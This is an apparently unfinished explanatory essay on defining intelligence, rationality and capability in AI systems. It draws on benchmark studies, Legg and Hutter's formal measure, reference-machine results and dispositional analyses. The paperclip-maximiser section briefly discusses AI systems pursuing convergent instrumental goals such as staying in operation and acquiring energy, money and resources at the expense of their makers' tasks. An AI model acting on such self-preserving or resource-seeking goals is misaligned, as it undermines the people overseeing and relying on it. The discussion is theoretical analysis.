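# Intelligence, rationality and agency in artificial systems: what a system can do and what it does

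## Policies, environments and scores

Intelligence, rationality and agency are properties that people attribute to systems that act, such as animals, people, chess programs and language models. Roughly, intelligence concerns how well a system solves problems or reaches goals, rationality concerns whether its beliefs fit the evidence and its choices fit its aims, and agency concerns whether it has aims. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists define these words differently, and writers on artificial intelligence often use them interchangeably. These writers also tend to assume that a system does whatever it could do. Both habits cause confusion when a system does something well in one setting and badly in another.

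Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, often fail to make full use of their abilities. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic a simulated set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure each block as many times as they liked, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. The researchers told the models about this noise and that repeated readings would help. Most models did reasonably well when they only had to report the height of one block. When they had to measure the blocks in order to build something, every model took significantly fewer readings per block, and most failed to find the best arrangement.

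Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to build two towers of about equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once, and three of the five readings were above 10 cm, which is more than the height of any block in the simulation. It wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but it built the towers without them, and the result was poor.

Suppose two blocks have true heights of 9.0 and 9.5 cm. With one reading of each, the shorter block looks taller about 35% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each cuts the error to a third and the chance of a mix-up to about 13%.

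Gemini seems to have lacked rationality more than intelligence. The models could estimate heights when that was all they had to do, but when a model had a task and noted an easy step that would help with it, it didn't take the step. Perhaps it lacked drive, which is close to how Everitt and colleagues see it. They also looked at more ordinary explanations. Poor planning doesn't explain much, because the logs show that the models nearly always understood that they had to measure first. The greater length of the text that a model has to keep track of in a larger task doesn't explain much either.

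A similar gap can have another cause. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) poses questions that each need one step of common sense and one of arithmetic. One question describes a garage containing a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical items must be stored there. The answer is five. Overall, sixteen representative models got both steps right 80% of the time when asked each step separately, but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly. People without special training got both steps right 79% of the time and answered 83% of the combined questions correctly, though different people answered the separate steps and the combined questions.

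This task has no tedious measuring to skip, so lack of effort is a weaker explanation here. Prompting the models to split the question into sub-questions only narrowed the gap from 29 points to 27, and the extra length of the combined question explains only a modest part of it. Alazraki and colleagues also found signs that questions mixing the two kinds of reasoning are rare in the models' training data, which suggests that the models were less competent at joining the steps.

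Newer models would get different scores on both tests, but the general pattern has persisted. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, still lists the problem that agents frequently fail a task as a whole even when they get most of the individual steps right.

### The model behind the definitions

It is easier to decide which of these words fits which failure if we first describe the system without assuming an answer. Most formal work on the subject starts from the same simple model, in which a system and its environment take turns. The system sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and, in many versions, a number that measures how well the system is doing. The history is the record of everything exchanged so far. A policy is the rule that maps the history to the next action, or to a probability for each possible action.

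*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very simple environment, a square grid with walls and a goal square. The system can move up, down, left or right, and a policy gives the probability of each move from each square. The system sees the whole grid, so all it needs from the history is its current position. Having a policy doesn't require the system to reason, plan or want to reach the goal, since a printed table of moves would also be a policy.

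A language model's actions are mostly pieces of text. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies the policy with the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. This makes the block experiment seem less paradoxical. Gemini had the same policy in both tasks, but the tasks gave it different histories as input, so it could estimate heights given one history and still estimate them badly given the other.

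The other ingredient is the score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give a standard version. Each state $s$ of the environment has a reward $r(s)$, and the return of a whole trajectory $h = (s_0, s_1, \ldots)$ is

$$r_\gamma(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_{t+1}).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward counts for about 35% as much if it arrives ten steps later. Since chance usually plays a part, a policy $\pi$ leads to many possible trajectories, and its performance is the average return over them, weighted by probability:

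$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[r_\gamma(H^\pi)\right],$$

where $H^\pi$ is the random trajectory that the policy produces. This is the expected score. (Marklund and colleagues also average over what the designer doesn't yet know about the environment, and over the designer's uncertainty about how to write down their own preferences.)

In this account, the rewards represent the designer's preferences, and the system itself may have different goals or none. "Metric" is the neutral term for a function that gives each outcome a number, which someone uses to judge decisions. There is often more than one reasonable metric. *What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car choosing a route, where travel time is an obvious measure of success but safety, comfort, fuel and tolls also count.

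An expected score also needs a baseline. Theorists often use the best score any policy could get, but Marklund and colleagues object that a policy can fall well short of the best and still do a lot of good. They add a second baseline, the score that would result if nobody deployed the system. A robot that knocks over a vase scores below this second baseline because it has made things worse, though not catastrophically.

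### A good bet that loses

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition that causes him pain and has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it.

Take years of life from now on as the metric, and read the 70 as applying to those who survive the operation. Without it he can expect 10 more years. With it he has a 92% chance of 15 years and an 8% chance of none:

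$$0.92 \times 15 + 0.08 \times 0 = 13.8.$$

The operation gives 3.8 more expected years of life than staying at home, before counting the pain. It would keep some advantage until the risk of death reached one in three, because $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 15 = 10$. A different metric can reverse the ranking, so "the better decision" has no meaning here until the metric is specified. If all that matters is being alive at the end of the month, staying at home is better, because the chance of survival is close to 100%, compared with 92% for the operation.

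Suppose he has the operation and dies. The outcome scores zero, but the decision still scores 13.8, because nobody could have known beforehand which group he would fall into. The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called a decision "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds.

People find this hard to stick to. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate such decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's choice to operate got an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the students were given the same odds both times. The sample was tiny, but the result held up when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one of the outcomes. The effect was larger, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, and was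 still 0.64 among participants who said that the outcome should not count.

Outcomes are still useful evidence. If an observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Repeated results can also reveal the odds. This second use matters a great deal for artificial systems, because nobody can work out a language model's expected score from its parameters. Researchers estimate it by running the model many times and averaging the scores. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 30 times on each task for each number of blocks. A single good tower would have been weak evidence of a good policy, because a model that measures the 9.0 and 9.5 cm blocks only once each will still pick the taller one about 65% of the time.

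### What a score leaves open

An expected score measures how well a system's decisions do on a stated metric in stated environments. Formal measures of intelligence combine these scores across many environments. A separate question is whether the system's beliefs and choices meet a norm, such as that beliefs should not contradict one another.

Alazraki and colleagues give an example that shows the difference between a wrong answer and an inconsistent one. A fitness app awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When asked only which of a user's events qualified, the model Llama 3.3 70B left out basketball, because two teams of five make ten. When asked how many medals the user had earned, it counted all four basketball matches and answered seven instead of three. The wrong total lowers the model's score. The inconsistency is a separate fault, and an observer could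 spot it without knowing the right answer, since the two treatments of basketball can't both be correct.

A choice can also score well when the reasoning behind it is bad. Suppose a physician recommends the bypass because the patient's birthday is a lucky number, and the bypass happens to be the high-scoring choice. A physician who chose that way for every patient would soon do badly. Bad reasoning tends to lower the score over enough cases, which is probably why people confuse good reasoning with high scores.

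The model of policies and environments can't settle whether a system pursues anything. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as any function from histories to actions and an environment as any function from histories to observations. Swapping the labels on the two kinds of signal turns every environment into an agent. A roulette wheel, for example, would be an agent that observes bets and acts by producing numbers. Something can therefore be an agent in this formal sense without having goals, so tests of agency have to require more than this definition does.

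Behaviour is also an unreliable guide to a system's goals. As Arghal and colleagues point out, a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with quite different goals may behave well for as long as that serves them. In one of their tests, a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to cross a grid that contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, but it also picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. The success rate doesn't show whether the model's only goal was to reach the square, whether it also had the goal of getting the key, or whether it went for the key only out of a habit picked up from text in which keys are worth having.

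The answer affects whether we should call Gemini irrational for building poor towers. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. If Gemini had picked up such an aim, skipping measurements may have served it well. The towers were equally bad either way, but calling Gemini irrational assumes that it was trying to build good ones.

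### Wei Dai's question

The computer engineer Wei Dai once asked how rationality is supposed to differ from intelligence when the concepts are applied to any agent, not only to people. Dai compared two definitions that seem to describe the same concept, both from the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. General intelligence was defined as the "ability to efficiently achieve goals in a wide range of domains", and instrumental rationality as the art of choosing and carrying out actions that steer the future towards outcomes one prefers.

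Rationality and intelligence have separate research communities, which Dai explains mainly by their history. People who studied rationality began with ideal reasoners that had unlimited computing power or already knew every logical consequence of their beliefs, and have since tried to adapt the theory to limited reasoners. AI researchers began with modest goals, narrow domains and very little computing power, and have been working upwards. If the two groups meet in the middle, the distinction may disappear.

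When people talk about humans, they ordinarily use "intelligence" and "rationality" to mean different things. Intelligence is the mental ability that IQ tests measure, and rationality is more like a set of learnable skills for overcoming biases. This distinction led Dai to a second possibility, that there may be no simple theory of how to reach arbitrary goals with limited computing power, and that general intelligence may take many specialised modules working together. Rationality would then be one of those modules, which catches and corrects the systematic errors of the others.

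The overlap that Dai noticed still appears in Molina's survey of the engineering literature, revised in August 2026. Molina reports that some authors count an agent as intelligent only if it acts rationally, meaning that its decisions aim to achieve its goals as successfully as possible, given its information and resources. Molina then presents several well-known definitions of intelligence as variations on this view.

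Dai's definition of rationality refers to one's own preferences, while the definition of intelligence mentions only goals and leaves open whose they are. This difference may matter more than it seems to, because an observer can score a system against any metric, including one the system has no stake in, but can't say whether its choices serve its own preferences without first finding out whether it has any.

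## Intelligence as the tendency to make high-scoring decisions

One definition treats intelligence as the tendency of a system's decisions to score highly on a stated metric over a stated range of environments, whatever the system wants. This comes close to the best-known definition in AI research, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), which defines intelligence as how well an agent can reach goals across many different kinds of environment. The two researchers drew on definitions written by psychologists. W. V. Bingham's mentions only solving new problems, while D. Wechsler's also requires a person to think rationally. Legg and Hutter kept the requirement to succeed and dropped the one about thinking, so their definition applies to anything that acts.

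### Luck, legs and deadlines

The word "tendency" excludes decisions that score well only by luck. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note; otherwise the questioner keeps it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player has settled on yes. But in the thirteenth round, unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who answers yes. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer no and survive. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck" and maintain that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

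Averaging over many runs, as Everitt and colleagues did to deal with chance in the block experiment, wouldn't help here. The gun comes out every time, so in this game a policy of answering no in round thirteen has the better expected score however often people play. The luck averages out only when the range of environments includes all the other games that begin the same way and in which the thirteenth note is as safe as the twelfth.

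The word "decisions" means that this definition of intelligence doesn't count physical abilities or resources, such as strong limbs or a large budget. Suppose a delivery robot can reach an upper floor by the stairs, the ramp or the lift, which score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 for speed. It takes the stairs. Later its legs are replaced with wheels, and it takes the ramp. Its score has fallen by 0.4, but it still picks the best option available to it. Another robot has working legs but waits for the lift, so it scores 0.3 because of a bad decision.

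It would be odd to say that the first robot became less intelligent when it lost its legs. It became less competent, meaning that it now gets worse results. Similarly, a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone, but it also has more workers and money than any of them, so its results don't prove that it makes better decisions.

Legg and Hutter's informal definition blurs this distinction, since an agent without legs can achieve fewer goals in most environments. Their formal model draws it more clearly by treating the agent as only a policy. The legs then belong to the environment, and losing them changes what happens when the policy sends the signal to walk. The policy stays the same, and so does its score over a range of environments that includes both working and missing legs. Processor speed and memory are harder to place, because a chess program picks worse moves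 on a slow computer. People disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should take such resources into account.

Under this definition, every judgment of intelligence depends on the choice of metric, as in the bypass case. People who agree on what counts as a reward may still disagree about how long to keep counting. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. Their totals are equal at turn 640, after which the explorer leads.

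The system also must not be able to control the metric. Legg and Hutter point out that an agent with complete control over its rewards could always give itself the maximum, which would make its score meaningless. They think the most accurate model would include a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and assigns rewards, but for simplicity they have the environment do this instead.

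### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted one number for how well a policy does in general. They called it universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected score in that environment.

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probabilities of its responses, so games of chance qualify. The limit on total reward replaces the discount factor. It keeps every $V$ between 0 and 1, and each environment's own rewards determine how much early success matters compared with late success.

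$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it in a loop. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average if simple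 environments have most of the weight.

A very complex environment can still be easy, if it gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want to reward agents for forming good hypotheses about their surroundings.

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. System A scores 0.9 in the simplest environment and 0.2 in each of the others. System B scores 0.5 in the simplest and 0.7 in each of the others.

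$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac12(0.9) + \tfrac14(0.2) + \tfrac18(0.2) = 0.525$$

$$\Upsilon(B) = \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac14(0.7) + \tfrac18(0.7) = 0.5125$$

A wins narrowly, although B does far better in two environments out of three.

Legg and Hutter check their formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores low because it can only play chess, which takes many bits to describe. A very basic learner scores higher than Deep Blue. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has brought the most reward.

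The basic learner also has obvious weaknesses. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a bigger one on the way down. The table covers only the next reward, so the learner mostly rests. An agent that looks two turns ahead climbs, and earns more than five times as much over those two turns.

AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter devised earlier, has the highest possible universal intelligence by construction. It considers every computable environment consistent with its history, gives each its weight of $2^{-K}$, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because no program can calculate $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter don't know where a human would come on the scale, but they suspect it might not be very high, since much of the brain is specialised for processing human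 senses.

Because $K$ is uncomputable, universal intelligence is also a definition and not a usable test. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing it with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes some fixed set of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to define the ideal cleanly and accept that any test only approximates it.

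### The reference machine

The shortest program for something depends on the programming language, so $K$ requires a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine made little difference, because one universal machine can imitate another if it first receives a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to any description.

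This is a good argument for prediction. A predictor that uses these weights to guess a computable sequence makes only a limited number of mistakes, and changing the machine adds only a constant to that limit. But in the formula for universal intelligence, $K$ is an exponent, so adding 10 bits to an environment's description divides its weight by 1,024.

In the example above, a difference of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking, even though neither system has changed. Suppose that on another machine the first environment takes three bits to describe and the third takes one. The weights are now 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so B scores 0.5875 and A scores 0.2625.

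In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that any policy a computer can run, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. AIXI can score close to the minimum if its own reference machine differs from the one that defines the score.

One of their proofs uses a reference machine chosen to make AIXI score badly. In one environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and every other first action leads to full reward forever. The reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

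Another proof leaves the measure unchanged and changes AIXI's own machine. For any computable policy, there is an environment that behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy, and then never gives any reward again. If AIXI initially gives this environment enough weight, it will follow the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never learns that departing would not have ended its rewards. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time.

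Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, but they couldn't find a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over machines, but none exists. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard, as Leike notes again in a later thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Short translators also give little protection. If the tiny reward in the second proof is 0.001, the rigged machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, though translating in the other direction takes far more.

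Other researchers have changed the measure. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) drops the single number and compares agents directly. It also objects to the preference for simple environments, because those with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes a measure that searches over goals and reference machines for an interpretation on which the policy does well, with a penalty for contrived interpretations. Changing the reference machine alters this measure by only a constant. But it measures how much a policy resembles an agent, not how well its decisions score on a metric someone else has chosen.

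If a system C scored 0.95, 0.75 and 0.75 in the three environments, it would beat A and B under any positive weights. Leike and Hutter proved that no such comparison is possible over the full set of computable environments, because no policy does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. At the point where two policies first act differently, one can always construct an environment that rewards the first policy's choice and penalizes the second's, and another that does the reverse.

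So a verdict that holds for every weighting requires a narrower range of environments. This seems a good reason to keep the words "stated range" in the definition, and to treat universal intelligence as a family of measures, one for each reference machine. The 2015 result rules out a measure that involves no choices, but it is a much smaller problem for a comparison between two robots on a stated list of deliveries.

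### Measures by rank

A score of 0.525 is hard to interpret by itself, because it gives no idea whether most policies would do better or hardly any would. Another family of measures counts the alternatives. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with the system's preferences over outcomes and works out what share of all possible outcomes are at least as good, by those preferences, as the one that actually happened. Optimization power is the negative logarithm of that share:

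$$\text{bits} = -\log_2(\text{share of outcomes at least as good}).$$

An outcome scores about 20 bits if only one in a million possible outcomes is at least as good. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because these fractions are often extremely small. For example, someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

In this form, the measure scores a lucky outcome as highly as a skilled one. Someone who wins a lottery with a million tickets has hit a 20-bit target. Yudkowsky also mentions a version for plans, which compares a plan's expected value with the expected values of all possible plans. Under that version, buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor plan, even if the ticket wins.

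One reader objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that raw optimization power in a single domain isn't the same as intelligence, which the post defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Another reader said that reaching the top of a single hill seems easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the same share of points is that high in both landscapes. Yudkowsky answered that the measure doesn't cover effort, because what is hard for one search method can be trivial for another. Chess might look pointless to a much more powerful mind because a short program can play it.

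Kosoy has proposed a version that applies to policies:

$$g(\pi) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\left[\,U(\pi') \ge U(\pi)\,\right].$$

$U(\pi)$ is the expected score of the policy, so a policy gets no credit for a lucky run. $\xi$ is a probability distribution from which to draw random policies for comparison. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the system, the system gets 10 bits. If half of them do, it gets 1 bit. Kosoy's original formula uses expected losses, where lower is better, and belongs to a more elaborate theory of agents and physics.

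*A universal score for optimizers* describes a similar measure for single actions. On such a scale, going from the top 10% to the top 1% adds about 3.3 bits, as does going from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. The post also notes that random sampling can give a lower bound on the score. If none of 1,000 random policies does as well as the system, the true share of policies that do is probably below 0.3%, so the system probably scores at least about 8.4 bits. Certifying 40 bits this way would take trillions of samples.

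Measures by rank also solve part of the problem of bodies, since they compare a system only with others that have the same actions available. The robot without legs took the better of two routes, but its score still falls. With three routes, a random choice matches the stairs one time in three, so taking the stairs scores 1.6 bits. With two routes, a random choice matches the ramp half the time, so taking the ramp scores 1 bit. The robot loses 0.6 bits because it had fewer routes to choose from. Giving two robots the same body is a safer way to compare how well they decide.

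Ranking policies against random ones still leaves the comparison between A and B dependent on the weights. With the same environments, weights and metric, the share of random policies that do at least as well can't be larger for a policy with a higher expected score. Kosoy's measure therefore never puts two policies in the opposite order from their expected scores, and its order for A and B reverses when the weights are reversed. Kosoy suggests giving simpler environments and simpler policies more weight, which makes the result depend on the reference machine again. The measure does add a scale with a clear meaning, on which a policy gets zero bits if every random policy does at least as well.

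Biologists have developed a related measure that does count effort. In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) divide the effort a random walk would take to solve a problem by the effort the organism takes, then take the base-10 logarithm. An amoeba that reached its food with a thousandth of the effort of a random walk would score 3.

### The paperclip maximiser's staples

Kosoy lists the fixed goal, as well as the reference machine, among the limits of universal intelligence. Jessica Taylor, who also writes about the theory of AI, has made the same complaint about the fixed goal using the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it turns mountains into paperclips and never makes a staple. On a metric that counts staples, it is less intelligent than a rickety machine that makes a dozen staples a day. Taylor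 thinks it is a mistake to judge a system's intelligence by a goal the system doesn't have.

Legg and Hutter's framework avoids this only if the agent pursues whatever reward it receives. A paperclip maximiser that ignores the reward for making staples gets a low score, and so does an agent that pursues the reward but can't work out how to make staples. Leike and Hutter point out that getting the lowest possible score is exactly as hard as getting the highest, because a policy that maximises reward becomes one that minimises it when the rewards are reversed. This minimiser, which they call AIXI's "twin sister", gets the lowest score even though it predicts as well as AIXI.

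A smaller example is a system that gets all of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A system that guessed would get about 50 right, and its probability of getting none right would be one in $2^{100}$, so the first system almost certainly has the information needed to answer them all.

Judging each system by its own goal requires a way to find out what that goal is. Kosoy notes that one can attribute to any policy the goal of acting exactly as it does. Every system, even a rock, would achieve such a goal perfectly.

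Taylor suggests instead that an agent is, roughly, intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, meaning intermediate goals that are useful for nearly any final goal. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both seek energy, for instance, because almost any large project needs it. Other common examples are money, knowledge and staying in operation. This definition rates the paperclip maximiser as highly intelligent without anyone having to consider paperclips or staples.

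But some systems have little use for energy or money. For example, a system whose only goal is to shut down as quickly as possible will press its off switch within a second if it can reach it, and will achieve none of the convergent instrumental goals. Taylor accepts that such a system is unintelligent under the definition, and considers its goal an especially unintelligent one. This is easy to accept in the simple case, because pressing a button doesn't take much intelligence.

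This is harder to accept if shutting down is difficult. Suppose there are 1,024 possible shutdown codes, and each attempt takes a minute. One system works out the code from its maintenance manual and shuts down in five minutes. Another system with the same goal tries the codes in order, which takes about eight and a half hours on average, and meanwhile charges its batteries and gathers data about the building for no reason. The second system is more intelligent by Taylor's definition, since it has acquired more energy and knowledge. The first scores higher on a metric of time until shutdown, which seems a better way to judge their decisions.

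Taylor could reply that the first system would have been good at gathering energy if it had needed any. In a discussion of the definition, Taylor considers an agent that consists of a goal module and everything else. The rest of such an agent could be capable of reaching many different states even though the whole agent isn't. Testing for this would be sensible if a system does divide in this way, but the test would measure what the system could do with another goal, not what it tends to do.

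Someone also objected that many tasks, such as answering one mathematical question, give a system no chance to gather resources. Taylor agreed that settings with many turns are more suitable. So the definition is best seen as one more metric that suits only some environments. It is useful to people who worry about AI systems taking over resources, because a system can score highly on it while doing badly at everything its makers asked for.

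### When a metric stops separating systems

A metric can suit its purpose and still fail to distinguish between systems. Suppose a test consists of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The best model solves five when the test is new, but later models improve until several solve 97 or 98.

By then, the test can't distinguish a model that can only just solve these problems from one that could solve far harder ones, because both get nearly the same score. It was also a poor way to compare models when it was new, because the best score was only 5 and every other model scored between 0 and 5.

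A score in bits still has a ceiling if the test does. If one random policy in 1,024 solves every problem on a test, nothing can score more than 10 bits on it, because the score depends on how rarely a random policy does at least as well. Leike and Hutter give an extreme case. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, they construct a reference machine that scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that every policy has the same expected reward. Every policy then has the maximum universal intelligence, but Kosoy's measure would give each one zero bits.

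Two agents can also get equal scores despite behaving very differently. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes an environment, the Garden of Eden, with one forbidden action. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of taking that action on each turn, and another has a 99% chance. After 100 turns, the first agent has a 37% chance of never having taken it, while the second has practically none. But over infinitely many turns both are certain to take it eventually, and their expected rewards are equal if measured in ordinary real numbers. The paper shows that, with an extremely carefully chosen reference machine, the Garden of Eden alone can determine the universal intelligence of both agents. Scoring them over only the first 100 turns would distinguish them.

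## What it means to have a capability that is not shown

A test score records what a system did under the conditions of the test. People often want to know what it could have done, but "could" has several meanings. For example, the claim that Gemini could have built good towers in the block experiment might mean that Gemini, as it was, would have built them if the readings had been accurate. It might mean that Gemini would have built them with a better prompt, such as an instruction to measure each block nine times, or with a tool that averaged the readings. Or it might mean that Gemini would have learned to build them if Google had trained it further.

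These are all claims about potential capability, but they need different evidence. Anyone with access to the simulation can check the claim about accurate readings by removing the noise. The claim about prompts is harder to refute, because a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet. The claim about training is even harder to refute, because after enough training it is doubtful whether it is still the same system.

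### The wire that goes dead

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A disposition is a property that something can have without showing it, just as a glass is fragile while it sits in a cupboard. Likewise, someone good at mathematics could solve problems they have never seen. Dispositions also come in degrees. A cook who makes bad pancakes still has some disposition to make them, whereas a rock has no disposition to play tennis.

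On the conditional analysis, the simplest account of dispositions, a system is disposed to give response $R$ to stimulus $C$ if and only if it would give $R$ if it underwent $C$. Likewise, a system has a capability if and only if it would succeed if something triggered that capability.

The philosopher C. B. Martin found counterexamples in both directions. A normal wire will conduct electricity if someone connects it to a charged battery. Martin imagined a device, which he called an electro-fink, that short-circuits the wire the moment anyone connects it. The wire is disposed to conduct until that moment, but it would not conduct if connected, so the conditional is false. A reversed device repairs a dead wire at the moment of connection, which makes the conditional true even though the wire had no such disposition beforehand.

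Both devices are easy to imagine in software. Suppose a chatbot runs on a large model but switches to a small one when a question mentions chemistry. The large model may know a lot of chemistry, but no user will see it answer a chemistry question. Another chatbot might run on the small model and switch to the large one only for chemistry. A tester who didn't know about the switches would underrate the first chatbot's usual model and overrate the second's.

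One repair, close to a proposal by David Lewis, adds that the system must keep some underlying property long enough to respond. Barack and Jaegle think such repairs fail. They argue that there are so many ways to interfere with a wire that the only description of the property that covers them all is "the disposition to conduct", which is what the analysis was meant to explain.

This seems less of a problem for language models, because their parameters are an obvious candidate for the underlying property. Requiring the same parameters to stay in use throughout the test resolves the cases of both chatbots. It doesn't resolve cases where something blocks the result without changing the model, such as a filter that deletes every answer about chemistry. Philosophers call this a mask, and their usual example is a fragile glass packed in padding.

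Barack and Jaegle give up on defining dispositions this way and keep only half of the analysis, which says that if a system has a disposition, then some conditional of this kind is true of it as it actually is. Actual wires don't short-circuit themselves, and a wire with a fink attached is a different system. In the chatbot example, the large model can answer chemistry questions, but the chatbot as a whole, including the switch, can't. Which of these matters depends on who is asking. A user deals only with the chatbot, but someone who stole the large model's parameters could get answers to chemistry questions without the switch.

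### Whose capability is it?

Barack and Jaegle also argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone. They start from the principle that nothing can be its own fink, which means that if a system fails when triggered and nothing outside it has interfered, it didn't have the disposition. Their example is a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The circuit will light a bulb that someone screws in, but no one or two of its parts would do so without the rest, so the disposition belongs to the whole circuit.

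Barack and Jaegle then describe three men with Alzheimer's disease, adapting a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto is trying to reach a museum in Manhattan. He turns at random, but the regular grid of streets limits how lost he can get, and he eventually arrives. Notto keeps directions in a notebook and arrives much sooner. Wotto has lost his phone on a walk in the woods and can't get back to his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the system that navigates includes the notebook or the street grid, since the men would fail without them.

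They raise an obvious objection themselves. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant. They call this problem "profound" and answer that something in the surroundings counts as part of the system only if the agent doesn't need it for every type of task. Otto needs oxygen to navigate, but also to play tennis and do mathematics, so the oxygen isn't part of the system. The street grid does count as part of it, because it helps only with navigation.

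Suppose Notto replaces his notebook with a phone that he comes to rely on for directions, arithmetic, shopping and everything else. Oddly, Barack and Jaegle's conditions would exclude the phone from the intelligent system because it does every job, although they included the notebook because it did only one. Barack and Jaegle don't claim that these conditions are necessary or sufficient, so the example doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that the boundary is in the wrong place.

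Otto can also be described more simply, with Manhattan as part of the stimulus: if he were in Manhattan, he would find the museum. Similarly, when a hammer breaks a glass, the hammer is part of the stimulus, not part of the glass. Barack and Jaegle describe Otto this way when they first apply their test to him. Since both descriptions predict the same behaviour, we don't have to treat Manhattan as part of the system. Their argument does establish the weaker claim that "Otto can navigate" is incomplete until someone says where and with what.

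### What it takes for a model to try

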